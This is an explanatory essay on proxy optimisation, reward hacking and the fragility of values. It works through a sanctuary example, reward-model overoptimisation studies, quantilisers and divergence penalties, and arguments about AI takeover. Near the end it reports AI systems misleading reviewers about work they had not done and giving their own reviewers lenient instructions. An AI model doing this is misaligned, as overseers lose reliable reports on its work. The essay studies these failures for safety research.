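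Complements protect V only if they remain complements when D is extreme. At the second sanctuary, the benefit had already disappeared at 10 hours of records. A drive that cannot be satisfied without the valued thing would give more lasting protection. For example, a manager who wants weight charts needs living animals to weigh. Suppose every hour of record-keeping requires a quarter of an hour of care to keep the animals alive. The manager then does best with 80 hours of records and 20 of care. The animals survive, but with less than half of their usual care, because the drive protects only the care that record-keeping requires.

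### Two other conditions for harm

Neth accepts Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first result but argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition to add to it.

The compactness condition is too weak to guarantee harm, because the main theorem also depends on an omitted attribute being able to fall far enough. Neth's example of happiness and beauty satisfies the condition, yet an agent that starts with 2 units of each and maximises only happiness still raises the total slightly, because beauty cannot fall below zero.

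The condition is too strong because it excludes every V that has a lowest possible level. If V can never fall below some level u, then every state with C ≤ 0 has V ≥ u. Those states do not form a compact set, because the condition ignores the attributes' lower bounds and so lets them fall without limit. But harm is clearly possible even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces the sum of happiness and beauty, x + y, with 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new formula ranks all the states exactly as the sum does, and an agent that maximises happiness ends up in the same state, yet the new formula fails the compactness condition that the sum satisfies.

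Neth proposes two conditions to use instead:

- Minimal Balance: in every possible state that maximises V, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound.
- Actual Balance: at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound at present, and every possible state in which that attribute is at its lower bound is worse than the present one.

Together with the first result, Minimal Balance implies that the agent misses the best state, and Actual Balance implies that it leaves things worse than it found them. Actual Balance depends only on how V ranks states, so the result is the same for both versions of the example. It rightly holds for an agent that starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, since no state without beauty has a total above 4.25, and rightly fails for one that starts with 2 of each.

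Neth's criticism is correct, and Actual Balance is the more useful condition for judging a drive. It comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it states outright that losing the omitted attribute would be worse than the present, but people can often assess that claim without knowing the whole of V. Nobody needs a complete theory of animal welfare to know that a week without any care is worse than an ordinary week. It is harder to judge whether the drive pushes care to its lower bound, which depends on whether the two compete for resources. A drive for work to take place in the east wing does not compete with care, because one hour of work can count towards both, so once every job is in the east wing, the manager gains nothing by cutting care.

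Neth acknowledges that these results concern only the long run. They do not show how soon V falls below its present level or how much good an agent might do before then.

### Agents that leave nothing out

An agent with some concern for everything that matters can still have this problem. Neth notes that a proxy can include every attribute and still weigh them wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such proxies in a model where V and the agent's objective both increase with every attribute but may trade them off differently.

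If the attributes have limited ranges, any agent of this kind that optimises fully ends up at the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that an objective of this kind can then drive V down to a level η or below exactly when some state on the frontier has a V of η or less. In their example, a restaurant's AI system values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. Some objectives that increase with both would still have it serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

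A sanctuary manager who maximises r + 0.5c does the same. This manager always prefers more care to less, other things being equal, but values an hour of records twice as much as an hour of care, so spends all 100 hours on records. The manager who maximised ln(c) + 0.1r still spent 10 hours on care.

Cross and colleagues emphasise that they have proved only that such objectives exist, and have no estimate of how likely training is to produce one. Their theorem does suggest checking how bad the worst state on the frontier is, which doesn't require knowing the agent's exact weights. At the sanctuary, the worst state is a week without care. But suppose there were only 30 hours' worth of facts to record each week, and further record-keeping were impossible. The worst week on the frontier would then have 30 hours of record-keeping and 70 of care. Any manager who gave care even the slightest weight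 would leave the animals with more care than they get now, however strong the drive to keep records.

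## Testing for the effect in trained systems, and limiting the search

Competition between a drive and an agent's values can stay hidden until the agent pursues the drive hard. To find it, testers can raise the optimisation pressure in steps, score each result with a measure of V that was not used in the optimisation, and look for the point where V starts to fall.

At the first animal sanctuary, the trustees could ask the manager for 10 hours of record-keeping one week, then 20, 40 and 60, while a vet measures the hours spent caring for the animals. If the manager uses up slack time first, care stays at 50 hours in the first three trials and drops to 40 in the last. Trustees who stopped at 40 hours of records would find no effect, so a flat curve is reassuring only up to the highest pressure tested.

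The shape of the curve is also evidence about the cause. If the test selects states from P by V + D, and D is independent of V, then V may fall from a peak when D has a heavy tail, but it never falls below its average under P. So if V ends up worse than in unselected states, that is a sign that D and V are dependent.

Testers need to measure V using a source of evidence separate from the one used in training, because raters who reward confident wrong answers in training will probably approve of them in the test as well. If the measure is noisy, the step with the best result will tend to look better than it is, so testers should measure V again at that step before relying on the result.

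### A stand-in for human judgement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran an early test of this kind on language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so in place of V they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. The gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict those labels.

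They optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that it writes answers with higher proxy scores. Both methods first raised the gold score and later lowered it.

Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved from the initial model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. With the gold score set to zero at the start, these curves fitted the results:

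best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly it later declines.

Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n. The gain falls back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If the peak came at n = 10, for example, the gain would reach zero at about n = 740. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain reaches zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

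Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

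The decline rules out the simplest explanation, which is that each proxy equals the gold score plus independent normal noise. If the gold score is also normal, such noise causes only regression to the mean, as in the second check. The noise can make the gold score's gain smaller than the proxy's, but it can't turn that gain into a loss.

Heavy-tailed independent noise could explain a fall back towards the starting level. However, the fitted best-of-n curve eventually drops below that level, and if real scores do too, the errors must depend on the quality of the answers. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself and keep rewarding it after extra length stops helping. They report that other experiments with the same set-up produced very long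 answers where people would have preferred short ones, but they give no figures.

The experiment uses the gold model as a stand-in for people, so it leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. That gap could make the true turning point come earlier.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), a later study of the same problem, used a different gold model and again found that true reward under best-of-n eventually fell as n grew. It also describes "hedging", or tuning the number of answers, or how strictly the choice follows the proxy, to stop near the peak. In one case, the proxy and the true reward disagreed only on the top 5% of 60,000 answers, yet hedging increased expected reward by about 10% over plain best-of-n, starting at around n = 50. With 50 random answers, there is a 92% chance that at least one falls in that top 5%, so a small region of disagreement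 soon largely determines which answer is chosen.

### How common the turning point is, and where it comes from

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small artificial environments where they could calculate the true reward exactly. These were grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and environments with random transitions between up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions, used one as V, and made ten proxies by blending in increasing amounts of the other. The proxies ranged from close copies of V to rewards with little relation to it, because two random reward functions in a large environment are usually almost unrelated.

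The experiments produced 30,400 data points, and true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of them. This percentage depends on the mix of environments and rewards, and it counts any fall from the peak, even if the agent ends up better off than when it started, so it should not be read as an estimate of how often real systems fail. The agents also started from random behaviour, which is much easier to improve on than a well-run sanctuary.

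Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall geometrically. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the entries, and the possible lists form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. An optimiser moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it hits a face, and then has to move along that face. This new direction may lower V even if the original one raised it.

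The sanctuary gives a version small enough to draw. Plot hours of records, r, along the bottom of a graph and hours of care, c, up the side. The possible rotas form a triangle, because r + c can be at most 100. Start at an average week, with r = 5 and c = 50, and let three managers climb as steeply as they can towards what they want:

| What the manager maximises | Hours of records and care on reaching the limit | Hours of records and care at the end |
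|---|---|---|
| r + 2c | 20 and 80 | 0 and 100 |
| r + 0.5c | 35 and 65 | 100 and 0 |
| r | 50 and 50 | 100 and 0 |

The manager in the middle row first raises the animals' care from 50 to 65 hours, then cuts it to zero. The manager in the last row has the unrelated drive. Because that drive is at a right angle to V, care stays the same until the staff run out of time, and then falls.

Karwowski and colleagues conclude that a fall is less likely when the angle between the proxy and V is smaller. The angle is about 27 degrees for r + 2c, 63 degrees for r + 0.5c, and 90 degrees for r alone. They also expect more falls under stronger pressure, because the optimiser gains less and less proxy reward with each step along the faces.

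### A useful means that becomes an end

An agent may also acquire a drive towards something useful in ordinary life. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a small reward for a useful means can lead to the worst possible result.

The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. At each step there, it has a small probability ε of moving to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. It can stay in the intermediate state or move on to the goal, where it receives a large reward, M. It then returns to the common state.

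Let ε = 0.01 and M = 100. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. An agent that keeps moving earns (100 − 1)/102, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designers mistakenly give the intermediate state a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal. An agent that keeps moving then gets a proxy reward of 105/102, or about 1.03 per step, while one that stays in the intermediate state gets 5. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. Any reward above 0.99 for the intermediate state, about 1% of the reward for the goal, would have the same effect.

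Nothing looks wrong while the agent behaves normally, because every visit to the intermediate state leads on to the goal. Marklund and colleagues point to two features of the environment that make the mistake so costly:

- States with a high reward exist, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- States that lead to high rewards later are easy to visit often, but have rewards of their own well below average.

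Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general result for environments with these two features to future work.

Marklund and colleagues do show how the mistake could arise in training. A common way to learn a reward function is to assume that people choose between short sequences of events according to the rewards in them. But people also choose things for what will follow, as when someone who dislikes vegetables eats them for their health. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward can reproduce the value of what comes later instead of the actual reward if people choose this way and the data compare single steps. This error is enough to trap the agent in the three-state example.

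In a longer version of their paper, Marklund and colleagues describe similar behaviour in an agent trained on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, and its learned reward function gave credit for reaching the top rung. It stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. It could collect credit for the ladder repeatedly but the true reward only once, since the level ends when the agent gets the key.

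### A stock word that spread during training

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traces a habit its models had of mentioning goblins and similar creatures in metaphors, a trait that has little to do with the quality of an answer. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The main cause was a reward for a playful style, which OpenAI had used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to be higher for answers containing one of the two words than for other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. The increase also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions grew by nearly the same proportion during training.

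These figures show that training can amplify a trait nobody meant to encourage. We can't tell from them whether the trait did any harm, because OpenAI doesn't report how answer quality changed as the words spread. The company describes a single "little goblin" as harmless and the repetition as harder to miss. A goblin takes up only a few words, so a model can mention goblins often without giving up much else. A preference for long answers would take more of the reader's time.

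To find out whether such a trait is harmful, developers could save versions of the model throughout training, record how often each one shows the trait, and have independent judges assess the same set of answers from each version. They would also need to increase the reward for the trait on its own, because improvements from the rest of training could otherwise hide any damage.

### Stopping early

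The simplest way to limit a search is to stop it before V falls. If developers can measure V at each step, they can stop at the observed peak. Otherwise, they need to assume something about how much the proxy and V could differ.

Karwowski and colleagues assume a known upper limit, θ, on the angle between the two. Their rule is to stop when the next step would gain less proxy reward per unit of distance than

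sin(θ) × (length of the proxy's direction)

The length here is that of the arrow representing the proxy reward. When the optimiser moves straight along the arrow, the proxy reward rises by that full length per unit of distance. A face that deflects the optimiser slows this rise, and if the rate drops below the threshold, at least one possible V within the angle θ would start to fall.

For the manager who maximises r + 0.5c, the length is √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12, and sin(63.4°) = 0.894, so the threshold is 1.0. The manager gains 1.12 per unit of distance at first, but only 0.35 when moving along the limit on staff time. The rule therefore stops the manager at 65 hours of care. If the trustees had wrongly believed the angle was at most 10 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.19, and the manager would have continued to zero hours of care.

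For a completely unrelated drive, θ is 90 degrees and its sine is 1. The agent may then move only in the drive's direction, and must stop at the first deflection. At the sanctuary, this means spending 50 hours on records and 50 on care.

The rule prevented a fall in every experiment by Karwowski and colleagues, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It has to stop if any possible V would fall, even though most would still rise. If the true angle is larger than θ, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

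The usual KL penalty in language-model training may have little more effect than stopping training early. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the proxy score a model could reach at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. They warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantiliser, which ranks typical options by score and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best option it can find. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the typical options could be actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them.

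Whatever the score favours, a quantiliser can raise the expected cost of an action to at most 1/q times its typical level, provided that costs are never negative. To prove this, let P(x) be the typical probability of option x, Q(x) the probability that the quantiliser picks it, and c(x) its cost. An option in the top fraction has

Q(x) = P(x)/q

and an option outside it has Q(x) = 0. (An option on the border gets something in between.) So Q(x) is never more than P(x)/q. Multiplying by a cost that is zero or more, and adding over all options, gives

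Σ Q(x) × c(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(x) × c(x)

The left side is the quantiliser's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the typical expected cost.

With q = 0.01, the limit is 100 times the typical cost. In an example from the first check, one state in a million is a disaster with D = 10 and V = −100, and D and V are otherwise independent standard normals. An agent that keeps looking for a D of 10 will almost certainly end up with a disaster. A quantiliser does much better:

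| Fraction q | Expected D | Chance of disaster | Expected loss of V from disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 4.02 | 1 in 100 | 1 |

Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the risk by ten but adds less than 1 to the expected D. The disasters here are all in the top fraction, so the risk equals the theorem's upper bound. An agent that accepts a moderate D can avoid nearly all the risk.

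Best-of-n limits expected harm in a similar way, because an option can win only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability on a single draw. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit as a quantiliser with q = 0.01. At the 60,000 answers that Gao and colleagues tested, the limit is 60,000 times the expected harm of a single draw, which is too loose to rule out serious harm if the worst answers are very harmful.

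The drawback of quantilisation is that the agent can only do what typical behaviour already includes. At the sanctuary, a manager with q = 0.01 would copy one of the five or so weeks with the most record-keeping in ten years. None of these weeks has more than 10 hours of record-keeping, so the animals are safe, but the manager could not try a useful new idea.

The theorem requires costs that are never negative, a condition that is easy to overlook. In the first check's parabola, V averages zero over typical states because good and bad states cancel out, but the quantiliser picks mostly bad ones. With q = 0.01 the expected V is −0.62, so the expected loss is above the limit of 100 × 0 = 0 that comes from ignoring the condition. The theorem applies if cost is measured as the shortfall from the highest expected V on the curve, which is 0.1. The cost is then 0.1 × D², which averages 0.1 over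 typical states, so the limit is 100 × 0.1 = 10. The actual expected cost is 0.72.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when quantilisation gives the best guarantee. Carey divides V into an explicit reward, which the designer writes down, and an implicit reward for everything else that matters, which the agent knows about only from demonstrations. If the implicit reward has an upper limit, quantilisation gives the best guarantee. If it has a lower limit but no upper one, either copying the demonstrations or maximising the explicit reward gives a better guarantee. If it has no limit in either direction, only copying gives any guarantee.

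Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks. In one, the agent had to make a one-legged robot hop forwards, but its explicit reward was for leaning forwards. In another, it had to drive a car out of a valley, with a reward for being further to the right. The third was video pinball, where the explicit reward was the game's score and the implicit reward penalised a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers.

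In all three tasks, agents that maximised the explicit reward did badly on the true reward, and the quantilisers did better. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than simple copying in the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than copying in the other two. One of those was pinball, the only task where the theorem gave a guarantee, which suggests that errors in learning from a limited set of demonstrations can matter as much as the theory.

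Repetition can also undo the protection. If an agent makes ten choices in a row and quantilises each with q = 0.1, it may carry out a particular sequence of ten actions up to 10¹⁰ times as often as people typically would. Quantilising whole sequences at once keeps the limit at 10, but requires a good model of how people behave over the whole sequence. MIRI lists repeated games as a weakness, along with the method's strong dependence on which options count as typical.

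### Penalising unusual behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues use a penalty instead of a cut-off. They maximise a proxy but subtract an amount that grows as the agent's behaviour departs from the base policy. They measure the departure by chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ (Q(x) − P(x))² / P(x)

Here P(x) is how often the base policy leads to situation and action x, and Q(x) is how often the new policy does. Dividing by P(x) heavily penalises doing things that the base policy almost never does. A quantiliser has a χ² of at most about 1/q − 1, or 99 for q = 0.01.

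Their theorem gives a minimum for the improvement in V. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and V under the base policy, and measure both in standard deviations under that policy. Then

gain in V ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The proof needs only one inequality. When the distribution changes from P to Q, the average of any quantity can change by at most its standard deviation under P times √χ². (This is a form of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.) Apply it to the quantity M − rV, where M is the proxy in standard units and V is too. Its variance under P is 1 + r² − 2r × r = 1 − r². So

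gain in M − r × (gain in V) ≤ √(1 − r²) × √χ²

and rearranging gives the theorem. An agent that maximises the proxy minus this penalty can avoid doing worse than the base policy. If the result is above the base policy's own score, V must have improved.

For example, suppose r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the proxy gains one standard deviation, the most that this χ² allows. V then gains at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. With the same χ² and proxy gain, the guaranteed gain in V is only 0.27 for r = 0.5, 0.05 for r = 0.1, and 0.005 for r = 0.01. For small r, this guaranteed gain is about (r/2)√χ².

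At r = 0 the theorem no longer applies, because it would require dividing by zero, but the penalty still applies. It has grown to exactly √χ², which the proxy's gain can never exceed. No change in behaviour can bring a net benefit, so the safest choice under this rule is to keep the base policy. This is reasonable, because pursuing an unrelated drive gains nothing for V.

The same inequality limits how much harm an unrelated drive can do, because V can fall by at most √χ² standard deviations. If developers hold χ² at 0.01, V can lose at most a tenth of a standard deviation, and the drive can gain at most a tenth of its own. Unlike the theorem about independent quantities, this limit holds for any dependence between D and V, provided that V has a finite variance under P.

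A small KL divergence does not give the same protection. In the third check's example, where a model gave texts with enormous rewards once in 100 replies, the KL divergence was only 0.15, but χ² was about 100,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five environments. One was the traffic simulation, where cars that maximised average speed without a penalty blocked the motorway entrances. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely, while the drivers on the slip roads waited indefinitely. The other environments were a pandemic simulation, an insulin controller for people with diabetes, a language model trained against a small reward model, and a robot that waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher numbers are better:

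| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

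Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the base policy. With the χ² penalty, every agent did better.

A penalty on actions alone failed in the insulin task because small changes can add up. An agent that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy at every decision, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty in the table also covers the states the agent reaches, so it can penalise this build-up. For a language model that writes a single reply, penalising actions is enough, because its reply does not affect which prompt comes next.

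Agents trained with the χ² penalty improved on the base policy less than agents trained on the true reward did, and the gap varied a lot between tasks. They achieved about 84% of the true-reward agents' improvement in the traffic task and 86% in the insulin task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The penalty also requires an extra neural network to estimate how unusual the agent's behaviour is.

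These results probably overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because the table uses the best strength for each one, which Laidlaw and colleagues identified using the true reward. The theorem recommends a strength of √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, but developers who cannot measure V may not know r either, and overestimating r makes the penalty too weak. In the experiments, however, χ² penalties worked well over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions.

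Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r strictly between 0 and 1 there is an environment in which some policy improves on the base policy by both scores, but the gain guaranteed by their theorem is never above zero. If the only way to improve is to do something that the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the guarantee disappears. Quantilisers have the same limitation. Developers who want an AI system to find new solutions therefore have to let it act in ways for which the old correlation provides no assurance.

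*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a way to relax this for best-of-n sampling. The method lowers each answer's estimated reward according to how unfamiliar the answer looks, then picks the answer with the highest corrected estimate. A very good answer can still be chosen even if it is slightly unusual. The method works as long as the correction is small for typical answers and large for strange ones, so it fails if an answer exploits the reward model while looking ordinary.

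### When the typical distribution moves

All these limits are relative to some typical behaviour, which training can change. In OpenAI's account of the goblins, a reward for playfulness made the goblin words more common, some of the model's answers became training data, and the next model used the words more readily from the start. A penalty for departing from that next model would not remove the habit, because it is now part of the base policy.

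Small changes can accumulate even if every round of training stays within its limit. If each round can at most double the probability of some behaviour, ten rounds can multiply it by up to 1,024. Developers can prevent this by limiting the total change from a fixed early model, although that also limits legitimate improvements.

Repeated rounds can help if people judge the new behaviour each time. Gao and colleagues consider a developer who divides the same total distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh human feedback before each one. If their formula holds in every round with the same constants, the final gold score is higher by β × d × ln k, and the turning point is k times as far away. They expect this result to fail when the rounds become very short. Repeated rounds also don't correct errors that the human judges keep making.

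## What this shows about the fragility of values

All these ways of limiting a search give up possible gains for safety. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends partly on whether strong optimisation for values that are only slightly wrong leads to a future worth almost nothing, a claim its defenders call the fragility of value.

### A future with one thing missing

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argued that the future would contain "almost nothing of worth" unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shaped it. He imagines three minds, each with nearly all human values except one:

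- One mind lacks boredom. It finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.
- Another wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they match reality. It feels as if it has made discoveries and helped friends, but has done neither.
- The last places no value on conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible.)

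Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be this harmful, though not that every omission would. He also argues that a superintelligent mind wouldn't see the omission as a mistake, because by its own standards it wouldn't be one. In his view, human boredom is just one way of seeking novelty that evolution happened to produce. Most other maximisers would explore only as much as was efficient, and then repeat the best option they had found.

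The three minds resemble the agents in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which push whatever their objective omits to its lower bound. But an omission destroys all the value only if the rest is worthless without the missing part. Suppose care at the first animal sanctuary consists of ten jobs, and a manager with 100 hours ignores one of them. If V is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each job, splitting the time equally among the other nine gives a V of 30, about 5% below the best possible 31.6. If V is the product of the hours, one neglected job makes V zero. Feeding and watering combine more like the product, because an animal needs both to live. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) also considers value as a product of factors when discussing how fragile a very good future would be.

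### Strange drives that did no harm in training

Yudkowsky and Soares no longer rest their case on such a near miss. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it implausible that an AI would end up with every human value except a taste for novelty. Engineers skilled enough to get that close could almost surely stop the AI from acting before they had finished. What they expect instead is a much larger miss, which Carlsmith reconstructs roughly as follows:

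1. Current training methods produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to well-rewarded behaviour.
2. The world that such a system most wants is worth almost nothing to people.
3. A superintelligent system could take over the world and get what it most wants.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is human evolution. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page of the supplement, they note that prehistoric humans were good at passing on their genes. Their descendants then invented birth control, and birth rates collapsed. The underlying drives had fitted evolution's "goal" only while people had few options.

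Carlsmith points out that natural selection couldn't shape human motives around the concept of genetic fitness, because humans didn't have that concept until recently, whereas language models learn concepts such as honesty early on from human writing. A model can understand honesty without being motivated by it, but having the concept makes training more likely to build a motive around it. Carlsmith adds that anyone who counts bad behaviour in new situations as evidence of strange drives should also count good behaviour there as evidence against them.

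In 2025 Carlsmith thought that good behaviour had carried over to new situations fairly well. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is less favourable. It describes AI systems that sometimes convince a reviewer they have done something they haven't, occasionally even when the reviewer is told to look for this. Systems that launch their own reviewers sometimes give them instructions that lead to milder reviews. The article tentatively attributes this to a general tendency, learned in training, to play down problems. This is a familiar human fault, so it is evidence of bad generalisation more than of alien goals.

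The argument that strange drives lead to a worthless world depends on search and competition for resources. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that flourishing people are rarely the most efficient means to anything else, so a few humane-looking drives would not be enough to prevent this outcome. An AI with drives resembling curiosity and a wish to conserve nature might pursue its curiosity without being conscious, and preserve humans only after editing them to suit its taste.

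Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an AI that gives a tiny weight, perhaps a billionth, to "free people getting what they want". A billionth of the universe would still be a great deal, but they think this concern would probably go wrong too, because the AI's other drives would distort it and because the phrase has many readings. The AI might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity, or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. They offer these examples as illustrations, not predictions, to show that a vague concern for people doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The examples don't establish how likely each reading is.

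### When small errors cost little

"Slightly wrong" can refer to the size of the error at each state, or to the size of a change in the description of someone's values. If it means a small error at every state, the fragility claim is false. Let U be the function that the agent maximises, and suppose that it is always within e of V:

|U(x) − V(x)| ≤ e for every reachable state x

Let x* be the best state by V, and let y be the state the agent picks because it has the highest U. Then

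V(y) ≥ U(y) − e ≥ U(x*) − e ≥ V(x*) − 2e

The first and last steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because no state has a higher U than y. So the agent loses at most 2e compared with the best possible state, however hard it searches. If the best state is worth 100 and U is never off by more than 1, the agent reaches a state worth at least 98. A loss of exactly 2e is possible because two states worth 100 and 98 could both have a U of 99, and the agent might pick the worse one.

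The proof uses only two errors, how much U underrates the best state and how much it overrates the state the agent picks. An agent that searches hard tends to pick a state that U overrates, so a U that is accurate nearly everywhere can still lead to disaster if it greatly overrates a few states.

Training checks the error only in typical states. Suppose the sanctuary's manager maximises

U = c + 1.2 × (r − 5)

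where c is hours of care, r is hours of records, and V is simply c. In ordinary weeks r lies between 0 and 10, so U is always within 6 hours of V. If that held for every possible week, the animals would get at least 88 of the 100 hours. But a week with 100 hours of records has a U of 114 and a V of 0, while a week with 100 hours of care has a U of only 94. The manager chooses the records.

The mind without boredom fits the same pattern. Leaving boredom out of a description of human values may be a small change, but it causes an enormous error in the state where one experience repeats forever. The bound is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's examples. It does show that approximation is harmless in itself, and that the dispute is about whether an approximation stays good in the states a powerful agent can reach.

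### Which errors, and which agents

As Carlsmith notes, the AI researcher Katja Grace has objected that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways for values to be slightly wrong. She asks exactly how complex and fragile values are. There is no single answer, because fragility is how much the outcome changes when the goals behind it change a little, and that depends on the kind of change and on what the agent can do.

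For example, suppose the sanctuary's 100 hours of care go to feeding, f, and watering, w, and

V = 0.9 ln(f) + 0.1 ln(w)

The best rota has 90 hours of feeding and 10 of watering. A manager who gives feeding a weight of a, and watering 1 − a, will choose 100a hours of feeding. Because V is logarithmic, we can express the harm as the percentage cut in all hours that would be equally bad:

| Manager's weight on feeding | Hours of feeding and watering | Equivalent cut in all hours |
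|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 and 20 | 4% |
| 0.9 (correct) | 90 and 10 | none |
| 0.99 | 99 and 1 | 13% |
| 0.999 | 99.9 and 0.1 | 31% |
| 1 | 100 and 0 | 100% |

The weights 0.8 and 1 are equally far from the correct one, but using 0.8 loses 4% of the value, while using 1 loses all of it. People will therefore conclude that values are robust if they picture small errors in the weights, and fragile if they picture omissions.

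The agent's power matters just as much. If the manager who ignores watering starts from the best rota and can move only 5 hours, the animals get 95 hours of feeding and 5 of watering. This does only as much harm as a 2% cut. The trustees could then notice the thirsty animals and correct the rota. When an agent's power grows gradually, the outcome depends on whether people can correct its goals faster than its influence spreads. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument assumes that the agent has escaped correction.

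### Different motives for the same thing

Another reply starts from how motives work in people. One student cares slightly more about grades and practises exam technique, while another cares slightly more about learning and sometimes forgets a quiz while reading about physics. Both reliably do well at school, though neither has a perfect definition of doing well. On this view, a value is something that influences decisions in certain situations, and people use their values to guide planning rather than searching for whatever would stimulate those values most.

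Suppose a mother wants her two children to work hard. One cares about working hard, and the other cares about her judging that he works hard. The second has a reason to look for any plan that would fool her, so her judgement would have to be right about every plan he could think of. The first has no such reason, and would even avoid tricking himself into believing he had worked hard, because then he would get less work done.

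This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that an imperfect motive is worthless. It also shows that the fragility argument often takes for granted that an agent searches for whatever scores highest on some internal measure. But the first child's safeguard protects only his own values. An AI that sincerely cares about smooth arm movements would not fool itself about them, but it might still make more of them by taking the land and energy that people need. Similarly, the two students behave alike only while good grades require learning. If someone leaks the exam answers, the student who cares more about grades has a reason to read them.

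### Unlimited wants and the cost of acting on them

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would probably keep wanting more resources even if most of its drives had limits. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they compare a person's wish for oxygen, which stops once the person has enough, with the wish to improve the world, which has no obvious limit. If even one of an AI's many drives had no limit, the AI would want all the resources that its other drives didn't use. Even an AI whose only goal was to paint a certain car red could use more resources to become more certain that the car was red and to stop anyone from repainting it.

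They compare this to how people treat chimpanzees. People destroy the chimpanzees' habitat because they want wood and land, and they want more land even when they already have plenty.

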